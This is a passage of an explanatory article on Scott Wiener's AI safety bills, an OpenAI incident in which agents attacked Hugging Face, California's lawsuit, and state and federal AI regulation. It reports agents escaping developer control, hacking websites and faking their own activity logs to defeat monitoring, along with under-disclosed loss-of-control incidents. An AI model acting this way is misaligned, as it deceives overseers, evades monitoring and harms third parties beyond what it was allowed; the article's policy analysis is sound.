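SB 53 may also come closer to covering the incident than Snow's answer suggests. Three of its four categories don't apply, because nobody was reported hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth, deception, requires no injury or damage. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The exemption for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior," and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is close to SB 1047's test, so if the incident met that test, it may also meet SB 53's. Snow's testimony came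 before METR published its findings, but the office's later statement gave no sign that its view had changed.

The audits would probably have made a bigger difference than the wording. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. The company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The nonprofits also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The first of SB 1047's annual audits might not have been finished by July, so an audit might not have prevented the attack. But OpenAI could not have stopped the auditor from examining its safeguards.

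### The responses

Newsom's office denied that the veto had been a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, noted that he had signed SB 53, also by Wiener, and said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." That is true of the law's scope, which the Department of Technology must review each year. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to revisit that definition on its own initiative.

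OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August. According to Constantin, it wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The proposed definition of the conduct to be monitored would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would not clearly cover a May incident, reported by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, unless confidential information was also at stake.

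The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to work on. Wiener leaves for Congress in January, so another legislator will have to carry any amendment.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told investigators it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that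 it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Both are much older and apply whether or not an incident was reportable. SB 53 does not prevent such suits, because its duties add to those developers have under other laws. It might also have supported a separate case, since a large developer can face penalties for breaking its framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk even when it had no incident to report.

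Bonta requested a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation, though a court could count the violations differently. The rest of the request could cost OpenAI far more. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would force it to change how it tests its models.

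## What does Wiener say about AI risk, and what does he want from Congress?

Wiener's account of the dangers of AI has changed less since 2023 than the remedies he proposes. According to Mission Local (2026), he took up the subject after San Franciscans told him that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, help create biological weapons or go rogue. They feared that a rogue model might manipulate people with personalised propaganda, crash financial markets or seize control of infrastructure. His campaign platform for Congress, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, lists mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical and biological weapons as dangers. In December 2026 he asked Congress to limit the computing power that companies use to develop AI, which went further than either of his California bills.

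### Promises and laws

In October 2025 Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the heads of the major labs had gone to Congress, the White House and Seoul and promised to test their models for safety. He said that he then tried to put those promises into law, and "now they all hate that." This was a fair challenge to companies that said they were already doing the tests, but their opposition doesn't prove bad faith. A company may intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to judge, after a disaster, whether it did.

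Wiener has consistently presented his bills as good for the industry. In August 2024 he said that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive," KQED reported. In February 2026 he described SB 53 as pro-innovation because it relied on disclosure and did not impede development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also pointed to its "lighter touch" for smaller companies. He would not call SB 1047 modest, but he thought both sides had exaggerated it, opponents by describing a much broader bill than he wrote and supporters by reading their own hopes into it.

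During that fight, critics called Wiener and his allies "doomers" and "decels", mocking names for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe or want to slow it down. In 2025 he answered that most people stood between the extremes and wanted both progress and protection. He cited polls showing nearly 80% support for SB 1047 in California. Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject meant much.

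Wiener was blunter after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, telling Mission Local in September 2026, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Critics had dismissed as science fiction the idea that AI systems might escape their developers' control and harm others, and the attack supports Wiener on this point. It does not settle how likely the worst harms are, because nobody died and the damage was far below the level either bill treated as catastrophic.

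### The congressional platform

In February 2026 Wiener was still defending disclosure. Critics said SB 53 let companies evaluate themselves, but he replied that the public and outside experts would evaluate them, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*. He thought the law would make a good national standard, though not the only one, and predicted that third-party audits might return under California's next governor.

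By May, Wiener was arguing in his platform that "transparency is not enough." OpenAI had not yet disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain the shift. It was partly a return to his earlier position, since he had told Frazier and colleagues that he turned to transparency after SB 1047's approach "didn't fly."

Wiener's platform would create a federal regulator for AI safety and security under civilian control. The largest developers would publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as they do under SB 53. They would also publish their complete model specs, which explain how they trained their models to behave. Developers could redact trade secrets, but the regulator could read the redacted passages.

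Companies might challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and the podcast's other host, raised this possibility about SB 53. Wiener answered that if companies had a constitutional right to withhold safety information, they could also refuse to make the financial disclosures that investors rely on.

Wiener's larger demand in the platform is for minimum safety standards, with independent third parties checking that developers meet them. Companies that fell short would face steep fines. If a lab repeatedly and wilfully broke the rules, a court could stop its development work until it complied. Wiener intended this power for companies rich enough to treat fines as a cost of business, according to Mission Local.

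Saikat Chakrabarti, one of his rivals for the seat, wanted the government to intervene earlier, by requiring labs to get a federal licence before training their models. Wiener's plan would burden careful companies less because they would not have to wait for permission, but it would not prevent a disaster caused by a lab's first violation. Its effects would also depend on details the platform does not specify, including the size of the fines and who would write the standards.

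Wiener also wants to revive the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers computing power, and to build on CalCompute. The platform describes CalCompute as a computing cluster created by his legislation, but SB 53 provides only for a plan that still needs funding. He wants the government to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems share human values and follow instructions, as aggressively as it funds AI itself.

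He would tax the labs and other companies that make large profits from using AI to pay for help for workers who lose their jobs to it. His example is a pharmaceutical company that uses AI to create scores of new drugs. The platform does not offer a way to separate the profits due to AI from the rest, which the tax would require. His platform also includes expanded unemployment insurance and Medicare for All, which would provide public health insurance for everyone regardless of employment.

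### The pacing proposal

On 3 September 2026, Wiener and four legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading labs to slow down together. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The labs would negotiate its terms among themselves, and independent third parties could verify their compliance.

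The framework would slow the development of increasingly powerful models until safety research caught up. The legislators wrote that such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They did not see the pact as a substitute for legislation. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's Senate office, linked the appeal to the Hugging Face attack and to GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

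Wiener did not join Senator Bernie Sanders in calling for a complete pause. He told Mission Local, "I think the genie is out of the bottle," explaining that anyone can already download and alter open-source models, many of them developed overseas. A pause by American labs would not remove those models or stop foreign developers from improving them.

The same reasoning counts against his own proposal, because members of the pact would give up part of their lead if some developers stayed out. That worry is influential in Washington. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's pause and about the risk that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race. None embraced the pause, though almost none criticised it.

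Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so the labs might need an exemption from Congress or assurances from regulators. They would also need a way to tell when safety research had caught up, and the legislators proposed no measure, verifier or penalty for leaving. The pact would also be voluntary, although Wiener has spent years arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Outside verification would make it stronger than the earlier pledges, since each lab could see whether its rivals were also holding back, but no lab would have to sign.

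### New York and Illinois

The other signatories had written their own AI laws. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Wiener's office says the RAISE Act builds on SB 53. Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen sponsored Illinois's SB 315.

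From January 2027, New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, the same as the maximum under SB 53.

Illinois went further by restoring the audits that Wiener had given up. Its law is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). SB 1047 would have required them two years earlier. It also included the 72-hour deadline, so the two states have together enacted parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed.

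Wiener has said that states are laboratories for regulation, and these laws are good evidence for his view. They also illustrate the industry's complaint, because a developer may now have to report the same incident on two different schedules.

### Federal preemption

Congress can replace state laws with a single national rule, a power known as preemption. It can also bar states from regulating a subject without setting any national rules of its own. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but some Republicans kept trying to revive the idea.

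On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sought a uniform national policy on AI and discouraged states from regulating it. The order linked federal broadband funding to states' AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

In his February speech, Wiener called the proposals to stop states from regulating AI "ham-handed." He argued that they were broad enough to block state laws against deepfake revenge porn, even if that was not the intent. He thought it absurd for Congress to refuse to regulate AI and also forbid the states to do so. He had seen a similar attempt when federal regulators repealed the national net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from passing their own, but a court overturned that ban.

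The industry argues that companies should not have to build the same model under fifty sets of rules. Rozenshtein put a more careful version of this argument to Wiener. He said states might reasonably regulate data centres, or the use of AI in hiring and renting, because the effects are local. But he argued that Congress should decide the rules for training frontier models, because how a lab trains them affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California.

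Wiener conceded that SB 53 had national effects and that fifty different laws would not be ideal. He said a state could still set conditions for companies doing business there, and suggested that states coordinate their laws. He would accept a strong federal law, but feared that Congress would pass a weak one and use it to displace stronger state rules. Rozenshtein has the better argument about who should ideally decide. Wiener's reply rests on Congress's record and is strong as long as Congress does not act.

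Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the California Democrats who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local in September 2026 that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna said it was better to regulate AI at the federal level. He blamed the OpenAI incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, and wanted an AI Safety Institute to oversee its use. Wiener now cites Khanna's legislation as an example of the strong federal regulator he wants, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Wiener and Khanna still differ mostly on whether states should act first.

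The United States still had no comprehensive AI law that September. McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to pass one, but that it might take time.

### The race for Pelosi's seat

Wiener's main opponents were Chakrabarti and Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor. Wiener and Chan advanced from the June 2026 primary, in which candidates of all parties shared one ballot and the top two went on to the general election. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan. Wiener led by 55.5% to 44.5% when Chan conceded on 4 November (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

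All three candidates favoured regulating AI, so they argued mainly over how to regulate it. Chan and Chakrabarti supported a moratorium on new data centres. Wiener opposed it and proposed making the centres pay for the strain they put on the grid. Chan doubted that AI would be as transformative as people hoped or feared, and prioritised protecting jobs.

AI risk became more prominent in September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly quit over safety. Canvassers began preparing for harder questions from voters, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). Wiener's campaign had already released a chatbot that impersonated Chan to attack her record, then lost control of its responses, according to *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (Axios, 2026).

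Money from the AI industry drew the most criticism. By June, Anthropic employees had made 69 contributions worth $202,199 to Wiener's campaign, according to Transformer, a publication that tracks AI money in elections. OpenAI employees also supported him.

Larger sums came from outside his campaign. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026). In October the group reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Federal law bars such a group from giving money directly to a candidate's campaign, despite the word "gift" in the headline, but it can spend independently, for example on advertising.

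The main committee on the other side was Leading the Future, which investors including Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants lighter regulation and had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It may not have spent against Wiener. The Information reported that the two camps had fought over Bores, who lost a congressional primary in New York, but as of late June were not facing each other in any other race.

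Chakrabarti accused Wiener of weakening AI rules after meeting industry lobbyists and then receiving the industry's support as a reward, according to New India Abroad. Chan questioned Wiener's independence at an October debate (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener said Public First backed him because he was the first lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation.

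Wiener weakened SB 53 in response to opponents, but that does not show he did so for money. Anthropic had publicly supported the bill, and its donations fit its stated preference for some regulation. The criticism is fairer as a warning about the future, since a company that helps elect a legislator may expect him to listen to it when he writes rules for it. Wiener's proposals since the election would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

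### First steps after the election

Hours after his victory, Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he would seek a place on a select committee on AI if Democrats formed one. He also wanted mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch, as in SB 1047. He called a new METR report on Anthropic "very concerning," Newsroom America reported. Many readers took the report as evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI meaningfully contributes to its own advancement. "We need to slow this down," Wiener said.

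He became more specific at an event in San Francisco on 3 December. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he urged Congress to take "very strong action" within its first 100 days. He called for a block on recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards were in place, if it should go ahead at all. He also wanted a cap on the computing power used for research, development and training, so that companies would use more of it for consumer products and safety research. He repeated his call for "a real regulator."

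These proposals go well beyond his platform. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limited how much computing power a developer could use. A cap would limit even a company that met every safety standard. It would also face the problem he had raised about a pause, since an American law would not bind developers overseas. The block on self-improvement would need to define the term precisely, or it might cover any lab whose engineers use AI to write code.

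Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener will join a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI, but that as a freshman he may have limited influence over the result. A bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax." Wiener said he was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress could rein in AI, and hoped it would not take a disaster to persuade the president to act.
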